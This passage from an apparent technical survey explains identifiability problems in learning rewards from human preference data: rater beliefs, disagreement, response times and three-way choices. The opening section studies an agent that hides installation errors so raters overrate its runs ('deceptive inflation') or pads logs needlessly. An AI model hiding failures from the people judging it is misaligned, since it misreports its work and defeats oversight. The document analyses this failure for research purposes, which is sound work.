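In one of their examples, an agent that can suppress error messages has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package for graphics cards. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or failed and hid the errors. Suppose skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values that log at −0.6 and, with β = 1, has a 99% chance of preferring it to a log that shows errors. An ordinary reward model then learns that hiding a failure is better by 4.4, when it is worse by 1. Adding more raters with the same belief would only reinforce this error.

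Lang and colleagues call the result *deceptive inflation*. The agent gets a higher score than the truly best policy would because it leads raters to overestimate its runs by more. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up true return to reduce how far raters underestimate it. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work, which normally prints no message when it installs successfully. If raters suspect that silence means the agent skipped NumPy, the agent learns to print long logs that the raters would rather not read. When each state always produces the same observation, any policy that gets the raters' top score but isn't truly best shows at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that doesn't get the top score.

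An analyst who knows β and the rater's beliefs can take them into account. Lang and colleagues prove exactly what unlimited comparisons then leave open. A return function G̃ fits all the choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ,

where c is any constant. The kernel, ker B, contains the changes to the returns whose expected value is zero under the rater's belief for every observation. Γ turns rewards for single states into returns for whole runs by adding them up with discounting, so im Γ contains the changes that some change in the states' rewards could produce. A change stays undetected only if it belongs to both sets. The possible values of G′ make up the *ambiguity*.

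In the CUDA example, the rater's choices leave some ambiguity about their values even if the analyst models their beliefs perfectly. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely and values each at 6. Values of 20 with suppression and −8 without it have the same average, so they imply the same choices. An agent trained on the 20 and −8 values would learn to suppress errors.

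In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears because runs share states. Silence could mean a successful installation or none, so the rater's beliefs alone would allow us to raise one run's return and lower the other's, but no change in the states' rewards does exactly this. Suppose comparisons of other runs have already fixed the reward of every state in a run that skips NumPy, and these rewards add up to 5. If the rater thinks silence is equally likely to mean an installation or a skip and values it at 8, the silent installation must be worth 11.

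The analyst must know the rater's belief more precisely when the rater thinks a silent installation is unlikely. If the rater puts its chance at 50% and the analyst assumes 45%, the inferred value is 11.7 instead of 11. If the rater puts it at 10% and the analyst assumes 5%, the inferred value is 17 instead of 11. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The factor relating the two errors depends on the beliefs and the environment.

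They also tested both ways of learning on four versions of the examples, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary learning never found the best policy. Learning that accounted for the rater's actual beliefs found it in three of the four versions, but they attributed one of those successes to luck, as the theory left some ambiguity in that version.

### What a model of beliefs requires

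Few people form beliefs about every file and process on a computer. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest modelling what raters expect about the features they care about, an idea developed in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). Each run has a true strength for each feature, such as how well the code works or whether it contains a security hole, and the rater forms beliefs about these strengths from each observation. The return is the weighted sum of the true strengths, while the rater's choices depend on the same weights applied to the believed strengths. The return remains ambiguous if the weights can change in a way that alters a true total but leaves every believed total the same.

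If raters never notice a certain kind of security hole, they judge every program as though it had none. The weight they give such holes then never affects their choices, so the data are consistent with any weight. If they notice the hole in some programs, their choices about those programs identify the weight. For example, suppose β = 1 and the log-odds are 3 against a program with a visible hole when raters compare it with the same program without the hole. The weight is then −3, and the analyst can subtract 3 from the estimated value of every program in which the raters missed such a hole.

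This correction requires the analyst to know which programs contain a hole and which holes the raters missed. It also assumes that the raters' weights stay the same whether or not they notice the hole. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* does not require an exact belief model. A broader model is enough if it can represent everything in the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Adding features helps meet the first condition but makes the second harder to meet, because the same comparisons must then determine more weights.

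The paper proposes building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models. One set would represent what happened in a run, and another what a rater would believe after seeing the log. Together they would have to capture every feature that raters care about, including those that raters fail to notice.

The analyst can't infer raters' beliefs from their choices alone, because the choices depend only on the product B·G. A rater who prefers the silent log may believe nothing went wrong, or may suspect a hidden failure and care more about a clean screen. The analyst could ask raters what they think happened in each run, but would again have to assume the answers are honest and correct.

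## Disagreement from different values and disagreement from mistakes

A model that assumes all raters share one reward function treats every lasting difference in taste as a difference in competence. The analyst can avoid this by letting raters have different reward functions, but then has to work out which disagreements come from values and which from mistakes.

Suppose 70% of anonymous answers favour program x over program y. It could be that 70% of raters always pick x and 30% always pick y, or that every rater wavers and picks x with probability 0.7. We can't distinguish these cases from anonymous answers, but we can by asking each rater again. Raters with fixed opinions always repeat their answer, while raters who waver do so only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so the chance that six wavering raters all repeat their answers is below 4%.

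A developer loses little by following the majority if the disagreement comes from every rater wavering. But if raters form two groups with different preferences, following the majority overrules the same 30% of people every time, and the developer might offer two versions of the assistant instead.

### What repeated answers and abstentions identify

Saravanan and colleagues generalise this example. Let m be a rater's chance of picking x minus the chance of picking y, so that m is 1 for a rater who always picks x and −1 for one who always picks y. Let μ be the average of m across raters and τ its variance. The share of answers for x is (1 + μ)/2, so a share of 70% means μ = 0.4. For τ, they prove that

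P(two raters disagree) − P(one rater gives two different answers) = τ/2.

Two different raters disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time in both cases. With fixed camps, no rater contradicts their own earlier answer, so τ = 0.84, the largest value a 70–30 split allows. If every rater instead chooses the majority answer 70% of the time, raters also contradict themselves 42% of the time, and τ is zero.

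A third quantity, α, is the share of answers that are coin tosses by raters with no preference. Anonymous answers allow every combination of α and τ that satisfies

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Repeated answers don't determine α, because a rater who tosses a coin each time contradicts themselves as often as one who forms a real but fleeting preference each time. Letting raters abstain distinguishes the two, provided that raters without a preference do abstain.

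| Data | What unlimited data identify |
|---|---|
| Anonymous forced choices | μ |
| Anonymous forced choices and same-rater repeats | μ and τ |
| Choices with an option to abstain | μ and α |
| All of these | μ, τ and α |

Two answers per rater to the same question are enough to estimate how much raters stably disagree, but not how that disagreement is distributed among them. Suppose 70% of answers favour x and raters give the same answer both times in 80% of cases. This fits a population in which 50% always pick x, 10% always pick y and 40% pick either with equal probability. It also fits one in which 55% always pick x and the other 45% pick x with probability one third. A third answer from each rater would distinguish the two populations, because the share who pick x all three times is 55.0% in the first and 56.7% in the second.

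The formula for τ also assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given that rater's m. If wavering raters repeat their first answer from memory half the time, their answers match 79% of the time instead of 58%. The analyst would then estimate τ at 0.42, half the possible maximum, although no stable disagreement exists.

Even a correct τ measures only stability, so it can't distinguish raters who overlook the same bug every time from a group that values y. Saravanan and colleagues say that τ may reflect lasting differences in values, different scoring rules, or different readings of the task.

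### How consistent real raters are

Real raters fall between the extremes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people saw two chatbot answers to a question they had asked earlier, one that drew on stored facts about them and one that did not. They said which was better, or that the two were about the same. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and favoured the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called that answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Random replies would match less than half the time because there were more than two options, so even the weak preferences probably carry some information.

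Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in their paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some unstable answers express no preference at all. They searched PRISM, where people score chatbot answers on a scale up to 100, for pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the scores were at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these, the prompt and answer were exactly the same. One person had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

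Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the person has no opinion to report. They called another 14 constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. However, non-attitudes and constructed preferences can't be distinguished from the scores alone, so the classification depends on whether the researchers saw any plausible basis for a preference in the exchange.

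Inconsistent raters can also differ from consistent ones in their average opinion. In a second data set, PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Dropping highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

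So an analyst who drops inconsistent raters may remove a more permissive point of view along with the noise. The result doesn't show that the remaining raters are right. Part of the gap may come from the measure itself, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering leads to better reward models. They also note that consistency checks miss people who read a question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each can apply that reading consistently.

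### Types of rater in anonymous data

Anonymous answers about many options can reveal more than answers about a single pair. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies a population with two types of rater, each of which follows the Bradley-Terry model with its own rewards. With five options, there are nine unknowns: four reward gaps for each type and the share of raters in the first type. The ten pairs of options give ten choice rates. The paper proves that with five or more options, the choice rates almost always determine all the unknowns, except which type is labelled first. Four options give only six rates for seven unknowns.

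The exceptions include some natural cases. Suppose half the raters value both A and B at 1, the other half value both at −1, and everyone values everything else at 0. Every pair then splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half the raters value A at 1 and B at −1, the other half do the reverse, and everything else stays at 0. The splits are identical even though everyone in the first population thinks A and B are equally good and everyone in the second strongly prefers one to the other.

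The theorem covers only two types and relies on the logistic curve. Also, a type may represent a kind of mistake rather than a group of people. Suppose 90% of raters have one set of rewards and 10% have the exact opposite. Their anonymous answers have the same distribution as those of a population who all share the first set of rewards but flip one answer in ten by mistake, as in Crowd-BT. An analyst may therefore recover both components without knowing whether the smaller one is a minority or a common mistake. Repeated answers from the same raters would distinguish the two, since members of a minority would keep giving the minority's answers.

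### The average reward

A developer who trains one assistant for everyone may care only about the average reward across raters. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that, in general, anonymous answers don't determine even how options rank by average reward. Suppose again that 70% of answers favour x. Everyone may value x more than y by 0.85, in which case x is better on average. Or 75% of raters may value x more by 2.64 while the other 25% value y more by 10, in which case y is better on average by 0.52. This is the same problem as lopsided noise, except that the variation is between people instead of between one person's moods.

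Like any sum over raters, the average also gives extra weight to those who merely judge more consistently.

An ordinary reward model ranks options by something else, the *Borda count*, which is the chance that a random rater prefers an option to a random alternative. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of rater:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
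|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it has the highest Borda count. The count also depends on which alternatives raters see. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and found that showing some alternatives more often than others could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions.

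Knowing which answers came from the same person helps here too. It lets the analyst estimate the variance V of the reward gap across raters and correct for it:

P(x over y) ≈ σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V,

where d is the average gap and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. This works only if raters differ moderately. For the population with gaps of 2.64 and −10, the formula gives a "probability" of 1.26.

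If every type of rater labels every pair, the average reward gap can be learned exactly from the pairs on which all types agree. Each type's log-odds of picking x over y equal its reward gap. If the types answer independently, their odds multiply, so the log-odds that all pick x rather than all pick y are the sum of the gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives the average. For two types with gaps of 3 and −1, the log-odds among unanimous answers are 2, and the average is 1.

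But the two types agree only 29% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no method that trains the language model directly on such data can use the pairs on which the types disagree and still guarantee the right policy. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results can use all the pairs, but it requires training more models.

### Separating consensus from disagreement

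If the analyst knows who gave each answer, and each rater's comparisons link all the options, the Bradley-Terry model with β set to 1 gives every rater their own scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, split these scores into a shared part and a remainder. Let S be a table with one row per rater and one column per option, in which each row sums to zero. They write

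S = γμᵀ + UVᵀ.

Here μ lists the consensus scores of the options, and γ_k is rater k's *sensitivity*, the factor that multiplies the consensus in that rater's scores. Each column of V is a pattern of disagreement, such as extra credit for terse code, and U contains how strongly each rater follows each pattern. Without the remainder UVᵀ, this is the rank-one model with a shared reward.

Many choices of γ, μ, U and V give the same S, so Yu and colleagues impose four requirements:

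- The consensus scores sum to zero, as does each pattern in V.
- The sensitivities average one, and each column of U sums to zero across raters.
- Each pattern in V is orthogonal to μ, so the remainder contains nothing that a stronger or weaker consensus could explain.
- The patterns are orthogonal to each other and have a fixed length, and the columns of U are orthogonal and sorted by size.

None of these restricts how raters may answer. The requirements on the sums of scores and on the lengths and order of the patterns are normalisations. The other two define "consensus" and "disagreement" by making μ the plain average of the raters' scores. An analyst who gave experts more weight would get a different μ from the same data. The real assumptions are that this average isn't zero for every option and that the remainder consists of a given number of patterns, all of different strength. Yu and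 colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons then identify every part except the sign of each pattern.

In one example, a coding expert and two generalists compare three programs. Program A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each generalist | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Consensus μ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

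The expert picks A over B with probability σ(0.5) = 0.622, and each generalist does so with probability σ(−1.75) = 0.148. If all three give equally many answers, the pooled probability for the correct program is

(0.622 + 0.148 + 0.148) / 3 = 0.306.

More answers only make the analyst more certain that B is better. A model in which raters differ only in competence doesn't help, because all three raters have a sensitivity of exactly 1. The disagreement appears in the remainder, which is (1, −0.5, −0.5) for the expert and (−0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for each generalist.

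The decomposition shows that one rater differs from the other two, but not who is right. We would get the same numbers if one rater had an odd taste for terse code and the other two had ordinary tastes. We side with the expert because we know about the bug, which isn't in the table.

Like β in the shared-reward model, sensitivity measures closeness to the consensus, not to the truth. Suppose a second expert considers the fatal bug worse than an incomplete program and scores A, B and C at 2, −2 and 0. On a panel with eight of the generalists, this expert's sensitivity is −1.7, while each generalist's is 1.3. Yu and colleagues warn against reading sensitivity as overall quality. They also suggest that a judge with a negative value may be malicious, but in this example that judge is the only rater who noticed the bug.

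Modelling disagreement improves predictions of each rater's choices. The method of Yu and colleagues correctly predicted 65% of held-out comparisons from Chatbot Arena, compared with 58% for both the pooled and the sensitivity-only model. In a simulation, six judges were reliable on mathematics and three on coding, and no method was given the subject of each comparison. Yu and colleagues' method recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, the sensitivity-only model in 35 and the pooled model in none.

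The ranking is much less robust when one biased source supplies about as many comparisons as all the other judges combined. In that case, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.62 on one data set, 0.17 on Chatbot Arena and −0.33 on a third. Because μ is an average over the panel, a large enough bias from one source dominates it.

### Values that differ between known groups

Another approach assumes that values differ only between groups whose members the analyst can identify. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends the Dawid-Skene model by giving each item a separate true label for every group. With probability θ, a rater reports their own group's true label, and otherwise they answer from a personal habit that doesn't depend on the item. The model can therefore treat disagreement between groups as a difference in values, and it treats disagreement within a group as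 error.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 500 items and 150 raters, 80% of them in a majority group and the rest in a minority. Each item received five labels. Across different amounts of disagreement and careless answering, the estimated θ correlated with the raters' true reliability at 0.81 on average. The average was 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes each item has a single true label, because MACE counts the minority's real differences as mistakes.

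Learning a small group's views takes many more labels per item. If five random raters label each item, a third of the items get no label from a group that makes up 20% of the raters. In another simulation, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the views of a group that made up 30% of the raters, but a group that made up 10% would have needed more than fifteen.

On real ratings from people of known age, race, gender and education, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on MACE's labels or on all the raw answers. The models did not differ significantly in predicting judgments of offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that those judgments varied from person to person rather than between these groups.

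The assumption can fail in two ways. The model treats a rater whose values differ from their group's as careless. And if all junior programmers overlook the same bug, the model scores the faulty program as the better one for junior programmers.

### Whether a rater can be mistaken

What counts as a mistake depends on the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

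Under *extension*, raters stand in for the developers and judge cases that the developers have no time to judge. A rater is mistaken whenever the developers would have answered differently, so even a sincere difference in values is an error that the developers may overrule. Coyne's example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When they selected raters, they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

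Under *evidence*, raters help the developers find something out. If the question is whether a program works, raters can be wrong, and their expertise matters more than how many of them there are. If the question is what a community finds offensive, whether raters can be wrong depends on how the developers ask. Raters can be wrong when they predict what most people think, but when they give their own views as part of a representative sample, the only error they can make is to misreport those views. In that case, a stable 70–30 split is the finding, and a majority vote would discard it.

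Under *authority*, raters decide how the system should behave, much as a legislature would, because they represent the people the system affects. There is no independent right answer, but raters can still misread the question or press the wrong button, and Coyne adds that a judgment about harm must be a reasonable view of what harm is. Asking raters again is a fair way to catch slips, but removing those who disagree with the developers defeats the purpose of consulting them.

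The same split between the expert and the two generalists could therefore call for different treatment in different cases. If the developers want to know which program works, they should follow the expert, however many generalists disagree. But a two-to-one majority may be enough if raters have the authority to decide how terse the assistant's code should be.

Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each kind of question: evidence about facts for medication doses, evidence about community standards for offensiveness, extension for tone, and authority for political controversies. But instructions often leave the role open. Under the InstructGPT instructions, raters had to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but the instructions didn't specify by whose standard. One rater may then apply company policy, another their own convictions, and a third their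 impression of public opinion. These raters would disagree consistently even if they had the same values and equally good judgment. Coyne suspects that this explains some of the low agreement between raters in published work.

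## Extra measurements: quality thresholds, response times and three-way choices

Most of the ambiguities so far arise because the data record only which of two options a rater picked. Data collectors can also ask whether each option is good enough on its own, record how long each choice takes, or show three options at once. Each of these can resolve some of the ambiguity, but only under a new assumption.

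### Quality thresholds

The *Gaussian reward model* describes each response by two numbers, a mean reward r and a spread s. The value a rater feels on seeing the response is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and the rater picks the response that feels better. If the two draws are independent,

P(1 over 2) = Φ((r_1 − r_2) / √(s_1² + s_2²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A large spread can mean that raters disagree about a response or that each of them wavers.

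As before, comparisons don't determine the zero point or the unit, which the means and spreads now share. Three responses have three means and three spreads, so fixing the zero point and the unit leaves four unknowns, which three choice rates can't determine. If all the means are equal, adding more responses doesn't help, because every pair splits evenly whatever the spreads are.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two quality thresholds are enough to fix both numbers. For each response, someone says whether it clears a low bar τ_1 and a high bar τ_2, such as "acceptable" and "good". It clears bar k with probability q_k = Φ((r − τ_k)/s). Let z_k be the number for which Φ(z_k) = q_k, so that z_k = (r − τ_k)/s. Subtracting z_2 from z_1 removes r, which gives

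s = (τ_2 − τ_1) / (z_1 − z_2) and r = τ_1 + s z_1.

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response clears them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.50. Then z_1 is 1 and z_2 is 0, so the mean and the spread are both 1. A second response clears the bars with probabilities 0.69 and 0.50, so its mean is also 1, but its spread is 2. Raters who compared the two would split evenly, so their choices wouldn't show that the second is riskier. One bar would not be enough, because a probability of 0.84 at a bar of 0 fits any response whose mean equals its spread.

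Placing the thresholds at 0 and 1 is only a normalisation. The new assumption is that the thresholds are the same for every response and rater. If raters expect more of answers to easy questions, the model will underrate those answers. The formulas also depend on the normal distribution.

Preference data seldom include such labels, so the researchers generated them automatically. They scored every response with a reward model called Skywork and two DeepSeek language models, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. They then trained reward models on preference data from MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench. Without thresholds, the Gaussian model scored 73.2%, slightly above the Bradley-Terry model's 71.7%. It scored 82.1% with Skywork's labels and 80.4% with those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the DeepSeek-V4-Flash version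 scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

The gains on RewardBench are weak evidence that identifying the spread helped. Skywork alone scores 93.1% there, so a model that learns from its labels may improve just by copying a better judge, and none of the competing models saw those labels. However, a model trained on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels and the HelpSteer3 preference data scored 83.8%, which copying can't fully explain because DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself scores 81.7%.

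Errors in the labels also affect the estimated rewards. If Skywork overrates long responses, for example, they pass the thresholds too often and their estimated mean is too high. In a simulation with known rewards, the thresholds still helped when the researchers changed 40% of the labels at random, but an error that always favours long responses doesn't average out. Each source also gave a response one fixed score, so the labels contain no information about how much people differ over that response.

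### What fast and slow choices reveal

If noise can have any shape, choices alone don't reveal which option a rater prefers, because a rater may usually choose the option with the lower mean reward. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can guard against mistaking the more frequent choice for the preferred one. They assume that a larger felt difference leads to a faster choice, but the analyst doesn't need to know how much faster. Psychologists find this pattern even when people say which of two numbers is larger.

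Let p be the share of choices that go to x. Let F(x)(t) be the share of the x choices that the rater makes within time t, and F(y)(t) the same for y. Then x has at least as high a mean reward as y if

F(y)(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] F(x)(t) for every t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the condition easier to read: whatever time limit we set, the rater picks x within it at least as often as y. The choices within a time limit are those where the felt difference exceeds some size. So for every size a, the rater feels that x is better by more than a at least as often as that y is. The mean difference is

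∫₀^∞ [P(x better by more than a) − P(y better by more than a)] da,

which can't be negative if the bracket never is.

Suppose a rater picks x 75 times and y 25 times, so p/(1 − p) is 3. The rater makes 3 of the x choices and 10 of the y choices within two seconds. F(y)(2) is 0.40, but 3 × F(x)(2) is only 0.12, so the condition fails. The choices of y are rare but fast, which suggests that the rater feels strongly when making them.

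This failure doesn't show that y is better. In the earlier example of lopsided noise, the rater feels that x is better by 1 in 75% of cases and worse by 7 in the rest, so y has the higher mean. If x were worse by only 2 in the other cases, x would have the higher mean, by 0.25, but choices of y would still be faster. The test can only confirm the majority's choice or leave the question open, because with no time limit it just counts votes. It would leave the question open in the earlier choice between a sure payment and a gamble, since the strongest feelings all favour the gamble.

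Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the noise is symmetric, as the usual models assume, the option with the higher mean always passes the test.

An analyst who assumes symmetric noise can also use response times to rank options the rater never compared. Suppose z beats both x and y 80% of the time, and let v be z's mean lead over x. By symmetry, z's felt lead exceeds 2v as often as it falls below zero, which is 20% of the time. The choices with leads above 2v are the fastest quarter of z's wins, so the slowest choice in that quarter corresponds to a felt lead of 2v. If that choice takes 4 seconds against x and 2 seconds against y, z's lead over x is smaller, so x is better than y.

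If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, the analyst can predict exact choice rates from response times. Suppose x beats z 90% of the time and y beats z 70% of the time. In half of all comparisons between y and z, y's felt lead is above its mean, and these are the fastest 50 of every 70 wins. Suppose these wins take up to 5 seconds. Then x beats y as often as x beats z within 5 seconds, which the analyst can observe. If x does so in 72% of all comparisons with z, the analyst predicts that x beats y 72% of the time. Without response times, the analyst would have to assume a curve, and the logistic curve gives 79%.

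### Separating caution from the reward gap

A more specific model of response times can estimate β for a single rater, which picks alone can't do. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a rater who compares two options accumulates evidence

E(τ) = rτ + B(τ),

where τ is the time so far, r is the reward gap, and B is random noise whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The rater picks the first option when E reaches a barrier a, and the second when it reaches −a. A cautious rater has a high barrier.

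*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses two standard results about this model. First, the log-odds of picking the first option are 2ar, so ignoring the times gives the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2a. Second, the mean response time is a × tanh(ar)/r, where tanh(ar) is the share of picks for the first option minus the share for the second. Dividing this difference in shares by the mean time gives r/a. The picks alone therefore give ar, and the picks and times together give r/a. Multiplying ar by r/a gives r², and dividing ar by r/a gives a².

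For example, two raters both pick program A over program B 88% of the time, so ar is 1 for each. One takes 0.76 minutes on average and the other 3.05. The faster rater has a gap of 1 and a barrier of 1. The slower rater has a gap of 0.5 and a barrier of 2, and so makes up for weaker evidence by deliberating longer.

Setting the variance of the noise to 1 per minute is only a normalisation for one rater, but using that value for every rater assumes they are equally noisy. Doubling a rater's gap, barrier and noise standard deviation together changes neither the picks nor the response times. So even with response times, the analyst can't tell whether the slower rater judges less reliably or cares less.

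Response times also help when one option nearly always wins. Sawarni and colleagues show that the error of an estimate from picks alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but grows much more slowly when response times are used. If the barrier is known to be 1 and the gap is 3, the better option wins 99.75% of the time. By their formulas, estimating that gap from picks alone takes about 34 times as many answers as estimating it with response times.

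Response times can also help determine which option has the higher average reward across raters, which anonymous answers alone can't do. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves this for raters who follow the drift-diffusion model with different reward gaps and the same barrier, even if each rater answers only once. The paper's estimator weights each pick by a function of its response time, counts picks of y as negative, and takes the average. The paper derives the only smooth weight function that makes the expected result for each rater equal that rater's reward gap, whatever the gap is. Averaging over raters then gives the average gap.

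The 70% share for x in the previous section could come from a population where everyone mildly prefers x or from one where a quarter of raters strongly prefer y. With β = 1, picks of x and y take equally long on average in the first population. In the second, picks of y take less than half as long as picks of x on average, because most picks of y come from raters with a very strong preference.

The analyst doesn't need to know the shared barrier b in advance. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from

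−log(mean of e^(−λT)) / √(2λ),

where T is the response time. This approaches b as λ grows, because a large λ gives weight only to the fastest answers, and how rare those are depends mainly on how far the evidence has to travel. In simulations and on data about choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, the method did as well as a version that knew the barrier, while estimates from picks alone stayed biased.

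Assuming a shared barrier is strong, since it amounts to giving all raters the same β. If some raters are hasty, the method treats their fast answers as evidence of strong preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) goes further and fixes everyone's barrier at 1/2. It studies reward models that adapt to a new type of rater from examples in their prompt, and shows that picks alone aren't always enough for this, but picks with response times are.

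### Reading time, fatigue and interfaces

These methods need the time a rater spends deciding, but a log usually records the total time from when the options appear to when the rater clicks. In the drift-diffusion example, if the analyst forgot to subtract half a minute of reading, the faster rater's estimated gap would fall from 1 to 0.78. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks this extra time may depend on the text, so pairs of long programs could look closer in value than pairs of short ones.

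A fixed reading time doesn't affect the test of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues for a single pair, since it delays choices of x and y equally. But if reading time varies much more than decision time, F(x) and F(y) are nearly the same, and the condition holds for whichever option has the clear majority. For the rater with felt differences of 1 and −7, the test would then wrongly confirm x. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that independent noise in the times doesn't invalidate the test when the felt differences are symmetric, but in that case the majority choice is right anyway.

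Fatigue and the interface can make response times misleading in other ways. A tired rater who clicks quickly through the last fifty pairs appears to have strong preferences. If picking y takes one click and picking x takes two, preferences for y look stronger than they are.

*ResponseRank* tries to limit such problems by using only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater. It trains the reward model so that the faster choices in a group tend to get larger reward gaps. Grouping by rater keeps a rater who is slow on everything from distorting the training. In simulations, the method matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61 to 83% of the data.

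Using the real response times in MultiPref didn't work. The raters there also had to state how strong their preference was, judge several qualities separately and give reasons, which may have hidden any link between time and strength. Ranking pairs by how far the four raters of each pair agreed did work, and improved accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking by the strength that raters stated gained only 0.6 points, which could be chance. But agreement isn't really an extra measurement, because it comes from the picks themselves, and raters also agree when they share a bias.

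### Choices among three options

The Gaussian reward model above draws the value of each response independently, but raters who like one terse program probably like other terse programs too. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) let the values of n options follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each value varies and which values rise and fall together. They prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of μ and Σ fit the same pairwise choice rates, even when the zero point and unit of the value scale are fixed.

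Each pair's rate determines only one number, the gap between the two means divided by the spread of the difference. With three options there are three such numbers but four unknowns, and each additional option adds one more unknown than it does rates. When all the means are equal, every pair splits evenly and the rates contain no information about Σ.

Suppose programs A, B and C have equal means and equal spreads. If their values are independent, each is the best a third of the time. If A and B are both terse and their values correlate at 0.8, C is the best 43% of the time and A and B 29% each, because A and B tend to appeal to the same raters. Every pair splits evenly in both cases, so only the three-way choices show the difference.

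Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way data determine μ and Σ uniquely under their normalisation, provided that no values are tied together exactly. They need the rates of all six rankings of three options, which can be calculated from pairwise and best-of-three choices. For example, the rate of the ranking A, B, C is the rate at which B beats C minus the rate at which B is chosen as the best of the three.

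The proof starts with the pairwise rates, which give each gap relative to its spread. Once these are known, the rate at which C beats both A and B rises steadily with the correlation between C's lead over A and C's lead over B, so it identifies that correlation. With equal means, the relation is

P(C is best) = 1/4 + arcsin(κ)/(2π),

where κ is the correlation between the two leads. In the example, 43% gives κ = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for independent values.

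The spreads of the three differences behave like the sides of a triangle, and the correlations fix its angles. The angles determine the ratios of the spreads, and therefore the ratios of the gaps. The result extends to more options because two sets of three can share a pair. The spread of that pair's difference must be the same in both sets, which puts the two on a common scale.

The number of choices needed for a given precision grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and no method can make it grow much more slowly. However, the guarantee requires far more choices when some ranking of three options is rare. Halving the lower limit on the probability of every ranking multiplies the required number by about 17 million.

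Cherapanamjeri and colleagues ran simulations with equal means and strong correlations, in which they predicted a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. A model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time, while one trained on pairs was right 50% of the time. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, three-way data improved the correlated model by up to about five percentage points, but that model was seldom better than a simple one without correlations, because differences in average popularity explained most choices in those datasets.

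Correlations can still matter for choosing a set of options. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the simple model gave fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people. The correlated model gave sea urchin and tuna, since many people who like sea urchin care less for tuna.

Analyzing three-way choices requires assuming that a third option doesn't change how raters judge the other two. This may be false for long texts, because a rater with three programs to read may skim all of them, or drop one after a glance and compare only the remaining two.

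### Stable bias

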